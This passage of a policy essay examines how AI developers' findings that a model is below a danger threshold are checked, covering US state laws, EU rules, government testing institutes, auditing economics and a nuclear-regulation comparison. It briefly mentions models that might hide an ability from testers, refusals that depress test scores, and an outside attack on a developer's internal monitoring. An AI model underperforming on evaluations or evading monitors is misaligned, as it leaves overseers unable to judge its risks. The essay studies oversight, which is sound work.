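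These duties apply whether a model is above or below a threshold, so a developer has to publish the result even for a model it considers harmless. That requirement might have prevented omissions like Meta's silence about its tests of Llama 4. But the summary does not have to include enough detail for anyone to check it, and a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explains that companies hold most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence. It also gives government bodies powers to verify the companies' claims, but this part of the system is less developed. The report advises California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, and nobody in the state government has to examine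 a threshold finding before a model's release.

The law makes some dishonest findings punishable. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, and a large developer may not make one about how it follows its own framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

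The law also makes an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company could face a penalty if it reported that a model was below a threshold and hid that it knew the model had refused most of the test questions. A company that sincerely relied on a weak but common test probably could not be penalized. The law therefore discourages lying about a negative finding more than being wrong about one, although honest mistakes are the more likely problem.

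Failing to follow a published framework is a violation too, which makes some voluntary promises enforceable. It also gives developers a reason to promise little. For example, an attorney general would find it hard to prove that a company had failed to make a "holistic judgment". Anthropic addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so its promises about outside review may not all be equally enforceable.

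SB 53 covers some models that are never released to the public. It requires large developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. If a company decides that an unreleased model cannot automate its research, the summary may be the only account of that decision that anyone outside the company receives.

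New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their frameworks, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Developers that make false statements will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

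The bill that New York's legislature originally passed would have gone further by forbidding a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court might then have had to decide whether a company was right to treat its model as safe, not just whether it had described the model honestly. The negotiated version dropped the ban. Illinois has since adopted a framework similar to California's, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

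### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

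Companies are therefore choosing auditors before they know the standards those auditors will apply. An auditor of internal controls might confirm that the right people signed a capability report, as Anthropic's annual procedural review does, or might rerun a sample of the tests and check whether the results justify the conclusion. Only the second kind of audit would examine a negative finding. Because the commitments are voluntary, the Accord sets no fine for a company whose finding misleads its auditor, although a false public statement could still break state law.

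### Government testing before release

Government institutes are the outsiders most likely to test a model before its developer announces a finding. The main ones are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Both rely on agreements with companies for access to models, and neither has a general legal right to demand access or to stop a model's release.

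Their testing has included models that developers later placed below a threshold. In late 2024, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic kept under baseline safeguards, and OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI rated below High. OpenAI also worked with both institutes on o3, which it also rated below High. According to its answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI gave outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates.

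This timing is valuable because an institute that waited for a company to declare a model dangerous would never test the models that the company had wrongly judged not to be dangerous. Early access also lets testers start well before launch, though results from an early version may understate what the final model can do.

The institutes usually test the model, not the company's reasoning about it. The AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks gave OpenAI strong evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol's skill, but OpenAI itself decided that this skill fell short of the Critical threshold. The institute would have needed OpenAI's own results and OpenAI's interpretation of the threshold to judge whether that decision was sound.

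Developers also influence which findings the public sees. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". The company has good reason to withhold some findings, such as details of a flaw that others could exploit. But a reader who finds no government result in a system card can't tell whether the institute didn't test for that danger, found nothing, or found something that OpenAI left out.

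The institutes also have limited staff and choose the models and dangers that seem most important to national security. They are likely to test a flagship model, but may not test a smaller version of it or a model kept inside the company, even though the developer could be relying on a finding that either of these is below the danger threshold.

### The rules side by side

| Regime | Who decides "not crossed" | Who outside the decision must see the reasoning | What changes if the model has crossed | Penalty if the finding is misleading |
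|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust; the public gets a summary | Safeguards report, yearly re-approval, notice to the US government | None in the policy |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The same two officers | Board, trust and at least 200 staff; outside reviewers if the trust asks | Compulsory outside review, but only for automated AI research and a heavily redacted report | None in the policy |
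| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Board committee has oversight; outside testing is discretionary | The advisory group also assesses the safeguards | None in the framework |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | The company | No body named, unless the model reaches an alert threshold | Internal councils must accept a safety case before general release | None in the framework |
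| EU Code of Practice | The developer | AI Office; outside evaluators also test the model unless an exemption applies | Stronger safeguards; the reporting duties stay the same | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The public, in summary | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | Up to $1 million per violation, with a good-faith exception |
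| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | Much as in California, with a new state office | Much as in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| White House Accord | The developer | Outside auditors, whose standards are not yet settled | Not yet settled | None; the commitments are voluntary |
| UK and US institutes | The developer | Nobody; the institutes test the model by agreement | No automatic change | None |

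## Why triggered cases get more scrutiny

Most company policies require a developer to write more and satisfy more people once it decides that a model has crossed a threshold. This could have several explanations, some of which justify it much better than others.

### Too few reviewers, too many models

A threshold rations scarce expert attention. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes the US government's testing body as "tiny" and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Private testers also have limited resources. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside researchers often share a single connection to a model and quickly hit its usage limit. One testing company was asked for a harder hacking benchmark built on unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

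Most models don't need this scrutiny. If a small model does worse at everything than an older one that experts have tested thoroughly, a second team of virologists would almost certainly learn nothing from testing it.

But the scarcity of reviewers is a reason to send them where they are most likely to change a decision. Under a threshold, they review models that the developer already treats as dangerous, but not models it has only just cleared. The leading models are also no longer plainly harmless. In February 2026, Anthropic placed its models in a "zone of ambiguity" on biology, where it could not argue strongly that the risk was either low or high.

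Developers can also help reduce the shortage of outside reviewers. Anthropic has argued that wider outside review isn't feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. GovAI replies that a commitment to work with such organisations would encourage people to create them. The White House deal may test this, since six large companies are now looking for auditors at once. They have also set a January date for board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

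### Something to inspect

A developer that finds a model dangerous usually adds safeguards, which outsiders can attack. One successful attack proves that the safeguards have a weakness. A failed attempt to draw out a dangerous ability proves much less, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

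This difference is real but smaller than it looks, because a tester can also show that a supposedly harmless model is dangerous by getting it to do the dangerous thing once. Reviewers can also check the developer's reasoning, which requires documents rather than a laboratory. METR found the missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey this way.

The explanation is also partly circular. Developers write little down after a negative finding because few rules require more, so reviewers have little to inspect.

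### Time and secrecy

Release schedules leave outsiders very little time. The table shows some of the testing periods listed in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which draws on public documents. An AI model collected much of the data, with spot checks, and many developers don't publish their testing periods.

| Model | Outside tester | Time for testing |
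|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the EU Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of this kind. Only METR's access to GPT-5, which began four weeks before release, comes close. Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop.

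Checking an argument can take even longer than testing a model. METR's review of one section of Anthropic's February report took more than seven weeks.

The schedule is just as tight for a model that has crossed a threshold, but its developer may have to wait for safeguards anyway. A developer that finds its model below the threshold can release it at once, so a review would delay the launch. The review can continue after the launch, though, since the model will probably be on sale for months and the developer can tighten its safeguards if the reviewers find a mistake. This wouldn't work if the developer had published the model's weights, because it couldn't take them back.

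Developers also have reasons to withhold information. Anthropic lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as reasons for redacting its risk reports. *The Singapore Consensus* notes that better ways to draw out dangerous abilities may also be hazardous to share. Without such details, an outsider may be unable to check a claim at all. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI assurance, uses "audit gap" to mean the difference between the access that a piece of evidence assumes and the access that independent verifiers have. For instance, someone who can only send prompts to a model can't retrain it to see whether it is hiding an ability.

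However, a model that has crossed a threshold involves at least as many secrets as one that has not, and more dangerous ones. SecureBio also received the unredacted text behind a negative finding when it reviewed Anthropic's text about Opus 4.6 and novel weapons. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to hold a review in private rather than skip it.

### What a developer gains from "not crossed"

The developers wrote most of these rules, and they usually gain from a negative finding because it saves them the cost of new safeguards and avoids delay.

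Anthropic has acknowledged the problem. As GovAI explains, one reason it rewrote its policy in February was that crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. This gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a crossing, which could have left people with a misleading picture of the risk. The new policy attaches lighter consequences to a crossing, which should make it easier for Anthropic to admit one but also makes the admission less protective.

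A developer has a stronger incentive to find that a model is below a threshold when the safeguards required above it are more expensive or difficult to put in place. Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, but thinks the safeguards it once planned for higher levels might be impossible for one company alone. The incentive is therefore strongest at the highest thresholds, where a wrong finding would do the most harm.

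A team that hopes to release a model can bias the finding without lying. It may stop improving its prompts a little early, or look hard for errors only in the results that suggest danger.

Outside testers feel some of the same pressure. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose.

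### The defence of lighter review

The best argument for giving triggered cases more scrutiny is that reviewers' time does more good there. If, say, one in five sets of safeguards on dangerous models had a serious flaw and one in a hundred negative findings were wrong, a reviewer checking safeguards would be 20 times as likely to be looking at a serious problem. The safeguards also protect the public from an ability that the model is known to have.

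The argument is sound if those numbers are roughly right. But if one in ten negative findings is wrong, as in the earlier testing example, a triggered case is only twice as likely as a negative finding to involve a problem. A missed danger might then deserve more attention, because the model would have only baseline safeguards. So the argument works well for models far below a threshold, but much less well for the rest.

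More reviews might also change little. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 outside evaluation reports. Casper, Singh and their co-authors found 179 results that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Companies may have fixed some problems quietly or without crediting the evaluator, and the study would not count those fixes. But if developers often ignore outsiders who find a danger, they may also ignore outsiders who object to a negative finding. This is a reason to require developers to respond to their reviewers, including those who review safeguards.

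Another objection is the burden on small developers. A thorough review costs about the same whatever the size of the company. If it cost $500,000, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the review, and one with $5 million would spend 10%. Requiring a thorough review for every release could drive small companies out of the market and leave the largest ones with even more power.

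That is a good argument against reviewing everything, but it barely applies to the largest developers' flagship models, which are the most likely to be near a threshold. California's law already limits its main duties to large developers.

One objection is that the demand for review never ends. If a developer's decision that no safety case is needed must be reviewed, then so must the reviewer's agreement, because the reviewer can be wrong too. Even leaving a minor model out of the system amounts to finding it harmless, and somebody would have to review that finding. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance services, and so has a commercial interest in the question.

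Each extra review is worth less than the one before. Suppose that 10% of negative findings are wrong and that each independent review catches half of the remaining errors. The first review cuts the error rate to 5%, the second to 2.5% and the third to 1.25%. The third review costs as much as the first but removes a quarter as many errors, so at some point another review isn't worth the cost. The first outside review has an added benefit, because it is the first judgement by someone who doesn't profit from the release.

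Auditors can also state how far their checks went. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a very high level of assurance, called treaty-grade, at which an audit's conclusions should hold even if the company cheats at every opportunity. Lower levels would provide less assurance. The paper also gives each conclusion a validity period, after which someone has to check it again.

A developer can avoid some of the regress by choosing which findings to review with rules that need no judgement about danger. If a lottery picks them, for example, nobody has to decide that the other findings are correct. The regress objection is therefore a reason to limit the layers of review, but it doesn't justify having none.

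### The borrower who cannot pay

Economists have studied a similar problem in lending. A lender can't see how well a borrower's business has done unless it pays for an audit, so it has to decide which borrowers to audit.

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, worked out the answer. The borrower promises a fixed payment. If the lender receives it in full, it asks no questions. If the borrower declares that the business did too badly to pay, the lender audits and accepts less. In symbols, the lender audits only when the return y is below some level γ, and the terms must satisfy

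payment after an audit + cost of the audit < fixed payment

when an audit takes place. Otherwise a borrower in real trouble would have no reason to ask for one.

Suppose the fixed payment is 100, and the business earns either 60 or 150. If the lender never audits, a borrower who has earned 150 can claim to have earned 60, hand that over and keep 90. If the lender audits every claim of 60, the lie fails. Auditing borrowers who pay the full 100 would achieve nothing, because they owe 100 whatever they earned. The lender should therefore audit claims of low earnings, because those are the claims that let a borrower pay less.

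An AI developer usually avoids further obligations if it reports that its model has not crossed a danger threshold. Yet under the company policies, that finding is mostly accepted on the developer's word, while a report that the model is dangerous leads to more questions.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) reaches a similar conclusion about people who can report their own harmful acts, such as a company that has spilled oil. Those who report pay a fixed penalty, and the authority does not examine them. It examines the others at random and punishes the guilty more heavily. If it examines one in ten and the fine is $1,000, keeping quiet costs a guilty person $100 on average, so they will confess if the penalty for confessing is $100 or slightly less. The authority saves the cost of examining people who confess and concentrates on those who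 say they have done nothing.

The same logic holds when audits are scarce. In one of Townsend's examples, the lender audits every report if audits are free. As audits become more expensive, the lender audits fewer reports, keeping to those with the lowest returns. Random audits can do better, and Townsend regarded this as a major criticism of his own simpler scheme. In the example above, if a borrower caught lying loses all 150, a borrower who cares only about average returns gains nothing by lying once the lender audits about 44% of the claims of 60.

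### Where the comparison fails

A developer sometimes gains from announcing that its model is dangerous. It may want a reputation for caution, or for customers to know how capable the model is. When Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) starts from this episode and builds a mathematical model of how such warnings affect a developer's competitors.

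In Ding's model, a warning helps defenders, but a rival may infer from it that the developer is ahead and speed up. Suppose that a warning is worth 4 to a developer and prompts the rival to speed up half the time. If a faster rival reduces an advanced developer's payoff by 6 and a less advanced one's by 2, the advanced developer gains 1 on average from a warning (4 − 0.5 × 6) and the other gains 3 (4 − 0.5 × 2). Preparing a warning also takes effort, so the advanced developer will stay silent more often. This result depends on the rival still being able to catch up. If the lead were too large, news of it might discourage the rival, and a warning would become more attractive.

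So a developer can have an incentive to find a model either above or below a threshold, and Ding's model doesn't show how strong that incentive is in practice. Developers do sometimes treat a model as over a threshold despite the duties that follow. Anthropic put strong safeguards on Claude Opus 4 without having established that it needed them, and OpenAI declared Astra Critical for cyberattacks. But a developer that wants to advertise a model can publish its benchmark scores without taking on those duties.

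The comparison also assumes that the borrower knows the truth, so an audit of an honest borrower finds nothing new. A developer may honestly not know what its model can do, and an audit can still find a missed route to harm or a badly designed test. The case for checking negative findings is therefore stronger than the lending example suggests.

In Townsend's model, audits never make mistakes, but an outside tester can miss the same ability that the developer missed. The lender can also collect what the audit shows it is owed. A reviewer who disagrees with an AI developer usually has no power to change the verdict, so the threat of review gives the developer less reason to be careful.

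Kaplow and Shavell's advice also needs a correction. A company that reports an oil spill has nothing more to do once it pays its penalty, but a developer that reports a dangerous model still has to control it, so somebody should inspect its safeguards. Their argument is a reason to inspect untriggered cases as well, not to stop inspecting triggered ones.

### How far below is far enough

After a false positive, in which a developer wrongly treats a harmless model as dangerous, the developer pays for safeguards it doesn't need and the model refuses to help legitimate biologists. But those biologists will complain, and the developer has a commercial reason to listen and can remove the safeguards. Nobody has a similar reason to complain about a false negative, in which the developer wrongly treats a dangerous model as harmless. The first sign of that mistake may be an attack, which the developer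 can't undo.

These costs help show when a review is worth having. It pays for itself if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the negative finding is wrong, d is the chance that the review would catch the mistake in time, L is the average harm that catching it would prevent, and c is the cost of the review. Suppose that a review costs $1 million and catches half of all mistakes, and that each mistake would do $1 billion of harm on average. The review is then worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 0.2%. For a model with a one in 10,000 chance, the expected benefit is only $50,000. If the chance is 5%, it is $25 million, or 25 times the cost.

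The numbers are invented, but they show why distance from the threshold matters so much. Scarce reviewers, a low chance of danger and the burden on small companies justify lighter review only for a model far below the threshold, because a mistake is much more likely near it. Time pressure and secrecy affect when and how a review should happen, however far the model is from the threshold. The developer's interest in the verdict is a reason for more outside review, especially when crossing the threshold would be expensive.

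A developer still has to show that a model is far below the danger threshold, and might be tempted to exaggerate the distance. But this claim is easier to check than a claim that the model is only just below. If the new model does clearly worse than an older, well-tested one under the same conditions, small errors in the tests won't change the conclusion.

When outside review is voluntary, the findings a developer is less sure of may not get more of it. Anthropic disclosed no outside check of its novel-weapons finding for Mythos 5.1, although it was less confident of that finding than of the one for Opus 4.6, which SecureBio had reviewed. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times, Anthropic also declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release.

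## Ways to check a decision that no case was needed

Like AI developers, operators of American nuclear plants may decide for themselves that something needs no outside approval. They make tens of thousands of these decisions a year, and their regulator has had decades to work out how to check them.

### Changes to a nuclear plant

A federal rule known as 10 CFR 50.59 lets an operator make limited changes to its plant without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016), by the agency's internal watchdog, describes the steps:

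1. Applicability: staff check whether the change would alter the technical specifications in the plant's licence, or whether another rule covers it.
2. Screening: they ask whether the change could harm the way a system does its job. If it couldn't, they write down why and go ahead.
3. Evaluation: if it could, they answer eight questions in writing. Most ask whether an accident or malfunction would become more than minimally likelier or worse, or whether a new kind would become possible. A single "yes" means that the operator needs the NRC's approval, in the form of a licence amendment.
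4. Records: the operator keeps its written reasons and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

Each reactor's staff carry out about 475 screenings a year, of which about five lead to an evaluation. So in about 99% of cases, the operator decides that no evaluation is needed. Nationwide, there are about 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year, far too many for the NRC to check them all. Its inspectors examine a sample at each plant every three years.

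One of the eight questions is whether the operator has departed from an approved method of calculation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC May I?* gives the example of a safety pump that, according to a complex computer analysis, must deliver 5,000 gallons a minute. The owner can't use an abacus to conclude that 400 would be enough and then install a smaller pump.

This question became important at San Onofre in California, where Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators in two reactors in 2010 and 2011 without seeking an amendment. That was normal, since 53 of the 65 American plants with steam generators had replaced theirs under the rule. In January 2012, a tube in one of the new generators leaked. Inspectors found unexpected wear in both reactors, and neither ran again.

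NRC inspectors had already checked the paperwork for the first reactor in 2009, as one of 35 items in their sample, and agreed that the company needed no amendment. After the leak, a special inspection team also found that the company had reviewed the major design changes as the rule required. But the team recorded a minor violation because the company had switched computer programs for a stress analysis without showing that the NRC had approved the new one for that use.

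The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) was more critical. NRC experts who reread the paperwork after the shutdown found conclusions without enough support and changes missing from the screening list. The Inspector General concluded that there was "no assurance" that the 2009 inspectors had been right. Senior officials disagreed about whether the company had needed a license amendment. One former regional deputy thought it should have sought one and that the NRC would have rejected the design. The acting head of reactor regulation said he could not tell.

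In October 2015, the NRC ruled in its *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* that the company's finding was consistent with the rule. But six months later, in *Regulatory Issue Summary 2016-03* (2016), it told plant operators that the company had failed to identify at least 14 changed methods that needed evaluation. Inspectors never followed this up because the plant had closed. Officially, then, the company needed no amendment, but the evidence for this is incomplete.

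The leak happened because the company had failed to verify the design against vibration from the flow of water and steam, not because of the screening. Nobody had recognised the flaw when staff did the screening, and the NRC pointed out that the rule is not a process for checking designs. An AI company's threshold finding has the same weakness. A reviewer who checks only whether the company drew the right conclusion from its test results will miss a fault in the tests.

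The reporting requirement also did little good. The Inspector General looked at the 21 most recent updates to plants' safety reports in two NRC branches and found that staff had reviewed only five within the required 90 days. Only two of the reviews mentioned changes made under the rule. Operators still have to send summaries every two years, but the NRC stopped reviewing them in October 2016 and relied on inspections instead.

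Nuclear operators have an advantage over AI developers because they compare each change with a plant that the NRC has already licensed. An AI developer usually compares its new model with an older one that no regulator has approved.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lists areas, such as recruitment and law enforcement, in which AI systems count as high-risk unless an exemption applies. Under Article 6, a provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for an assessment. The provider must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market. The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, as the data protection consultancy DATUREX explains.

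The provider must also register the exempted system in an EU database. The European Commission proposed abolishing this duty, but Parliament and the Council restored it, according to the law-firm briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps registration but deletes two of the nine items that a provider had to submit. One was the list of countries where the system is available. The other was "a short summary of the grounds" for the finding, according to Statewatch's *Annex II*.

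The current version of the European Commission's *Annex VIII* still requires a provider to name the legal condition it relies on. The public can therefore learn that a company considers its recruitment tool merely preparatory, but not why. National authorities can demand the full assessment, and *Article 80* requires them to evaluate the system themselves if they have sufficient reason to doubt it. They can order corrections, and a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules faces a fine. The classification rules for these areas don't apply until December 2027, so there is no record yet of how well this works.

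Even without the reasons, the register is useful because it lists the negative findings, and an inspector needs that list to draw a fair sample. Frontier AI has no public equivalent. A system card usually covers one release, and a finding about a minor update or an internal model may not appear in public.

### What each check would test

The table sets out six ways to check a developer's finding that a model is below a threshold.

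| Check | What it tests | Access it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Whether chance or better elicitation could close the gap | Scores and cut-offs | Strong safeguards on some harmless models |
| Written prediction of what would overturn the finding | Whether the finding still holds after release | None beyond publication | Some staff time |
| Repeat tests by outsiders | Scores and elicitation, and coverage if the outsiders choose their own tasks | A version that doesn't refuse, fine-tuning and a large computing budget | Specialist work on every model |
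| Audits of a random sample | Any premise, but only for the findings in the sample | A complete list of findings, then records, staff and the model | Depends on the size of the sample |
| Review on a fixed schedule | Whether earlier findings still hold, including those on internal models | Much the same as an employee's | A standing team of reviewers |
| Precautionary designation by default | Nothing, but it makes a mistaken finding less harmful | None | Safeguards, and refusals that hinder legitimate users |

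### Margins and written predictions

The EU Code of Practice and OpenAI's governance framework both call for safety margins, and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds do a similar job. A margin has to be larger than the likely error in the test. If better elicitation could multiply a score s by a factor g, the model is safely below the cut-off T only when

s × g < T

If g were about 1.9, as it was for Claude Sonnet 3.5 in software repair, a model would have to score below about 53% of the cut-off. Many harmless models would score higher than that and would need stronger safeguards.

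A margin does not protect against a route to harm that the tests leave out, such as the use of specialised biological design tools. A developer that sets its own margin can also reduce it when a valuable model comes too close to the threshold.

A written prediction takes less work. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that every audit finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important assumption fails. The EU Code has a similar requirement for Model Reports. An outsider should be able to tell when the condition for lapsing has been met. For example, the finding could lapse if anyone gets the model to score above 60% on the same tasks for less than $10,000. A condition like "if significant new evidence emerges" is useless, because the developer can always decide that the evidence isn't significant.

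Even a precise prediction is useless as a check if nobody watches for the event, as the NRC's unread reports show. Someone outside the company should therefore have the job of watching for it and the authority to say that it has happened.

### Repeat tests by outsiders

SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biological tests of any model it buys or deploys. Developers that submit their models and address the risks found would get some protection from lawsuits. Currently, companies often decide what outside testers may test, and companies don't have to act on the results.

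SecureBio also wants standard tests, run in the same configuration each time, so that models can be compared more fairly. But a second team that uses the same prompts and tasks will repeat any mistake in them. Outsiders therefore need to rerun the developer's tests to catch errors, and then try other tasks and better elicitation to find what those tests missed.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) compares audits of models with audits of a company's systems and governance. Model audits give the strongest direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they cost the most, delay releases the most and go out of date fastest.

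Some claims are also harder to replicate than a test score. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a shared limit on cyber risk that depends on both what a model can do and who can use it. Outsiders could measure the model's skill with standard simulated attacks. But if a developer argues that risk is low because only trusted customers have access, outsiders would also have to examine the developer's identity checks, its monitoring, the security of customers' accounts and its defences against theft of the model. The paper estimates that staying below a $1 billion benchmark would require cutting effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. A small leak could undo a reduction that large, and the paper argues that only a body that can compel audits could verify it.

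### Random samples and fixed schedules

Random audits come from fields such as nuclear inspection and the economics of law enforcement. The nearest proposal in frontier AI is unannounced reviews, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists as one option for assessors working inside a company. Both are attractive because a developer has to prepare every finding as though someone will read it.

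The NRC can sample from 49,000 decisions a year, but a frontier developer may make only a few dozen. With so few, a simple lottery would mostly pick models far below every threshold. It makes more sense to pick findings near a threshold more often, while leaving some chance of picking each of the others in case the developer has misjudged how far they are from a threshold.

San Onofre shows that picking the right case isn't enough. The 2009 sample included the steam generators, and the inspector who reviewed them followed the guidance. He later said that he might have probed further with the experience he had gained since. Inspectors and managers agreed that the NRC needed better training for this work.

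Auditors also need to see what a company left out. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them, so they could easily miss a test that the company ran but didn't mention. The paper recommends that the leading developers soon move to the second level, where auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. To keep auditors independent, the paper recommends that they disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also proposes a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

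Under a fixed schedule, a review takes place whether or not the developer thinks a model has crossed a threshold. Charnock and colleagues go further and recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Assessors would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information. They accept that this would expose trade secrets and take up staff time. Companies could limit these problems by supervising the assessors and restricting what they take off the premises.

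The early trials were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

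Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with monitoring, security controls and alignment, so a developer could follow their advice in full without anyone checking its threshold findings. METR's proposal to analyse how much automation is speeding up the growth of AI capabilities inside a company would partly fill this gap. Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the audit covers compliance with the state's law, so the auditor might never check whether a finding was correct.

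Scheduled reviews can also come too late. If reviews are quarterly, a model released just after one could be on sale for almost three months before the next, so major releases need their own review.

### Treating the model as over the threshold

Anthropic's 2025 policy made precautionary designation the default whenever the company couldn't show that a model was below a threshold, as happened with Claude Opus 4. SecureBio proposes a similar default for biology, a national standard under which unverified users would not get access to advanced biological capabilities.

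This is the only one of the six checks that still protects people if every test has missed the danger. But it works only where effective safeguards exist, and the developer still needs a finding that the model is below the next threshold up. Once the safeguards are in place, the developer also has less reason to find out what the model can do, although knowing this would help it judge whether they are strong enough.

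### One finding through a sampled audit

Suppose, as an invented example of several of these checks working together, that a developer sets a cut-off of 60 before giving a new model 100 private hacking tasks. The model solves 52, and the developer releases it with baseline safeguards. The developer also states in writing that the finding will lapse if the model scores within five points of the cut-off on a retest.

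An outside auditor has a list of the company's 20 negative findings from the past six months. Four are within ten points of a cut-off. She randomly picks two of those four and two of the other 16. Her sample includes the hacking result.

She starts with the records, which show that the model refused nine of the 48 tasks it failed and ran out of computing budget on another six. Those 15 failures reveal little about its ability. The test was also small. If the tasks are a fair sample of the relevant work, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 52 runs from about 42 to 62, which includes the cut-off.

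She then reruns the 15 tasks with a larger budget and a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

| | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Original score | 52 of 100 |
| Tasks the model had refused | 4 of 9 |
| Tasks on which it had run out of budget | 3 of 6 |
| Corrected score | 59 of 100 |

Rerunning only failures can't lower a score, so she also checks the 52 original successes for cheating and finds none.

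The corrected score of 59 is below the cut-off of 60 but within five points of it, so the finding lapses under the company's own written condition. The auditor concludes that the company can't rule out that the model is dangerous, though she hasn't shown that it is, and the company adds stronger safeguards as a precaution. Without the written condition, they could have argued for weeks about whether a score one point below the cut-off was low enough.

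If each audit takes one person three weeks, as METR's first trial did, the four audits take 12 person-weeks every six months. If an audit catches 60% of the mistakes in the findings it examines, a mistaken finding near a cut-off has a 30% chance of being caught in that round (0.5 × 0.6), and one further away has a 7.5% chance (0.125 × 0.6). That may be enough to discourage carelessness, but 70% of the mistakes near a cut-off would still be missed. Auditing all four closest findings would take another six person-weeks and double the chance of catching such a mistake to 60%. Because so few findings are near a cut-off, it makes sense to audit all of them and sample the rest at random.

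The auditor in this example used the developer's 100 tasks. If the model's most dangerous skill were tricking employees into revealing their passwords, and none of the tasks tested for it, she could have rerun all 100 without discovering it. To find that skill, she would need time with the model and the freedom to choose her own tasks.
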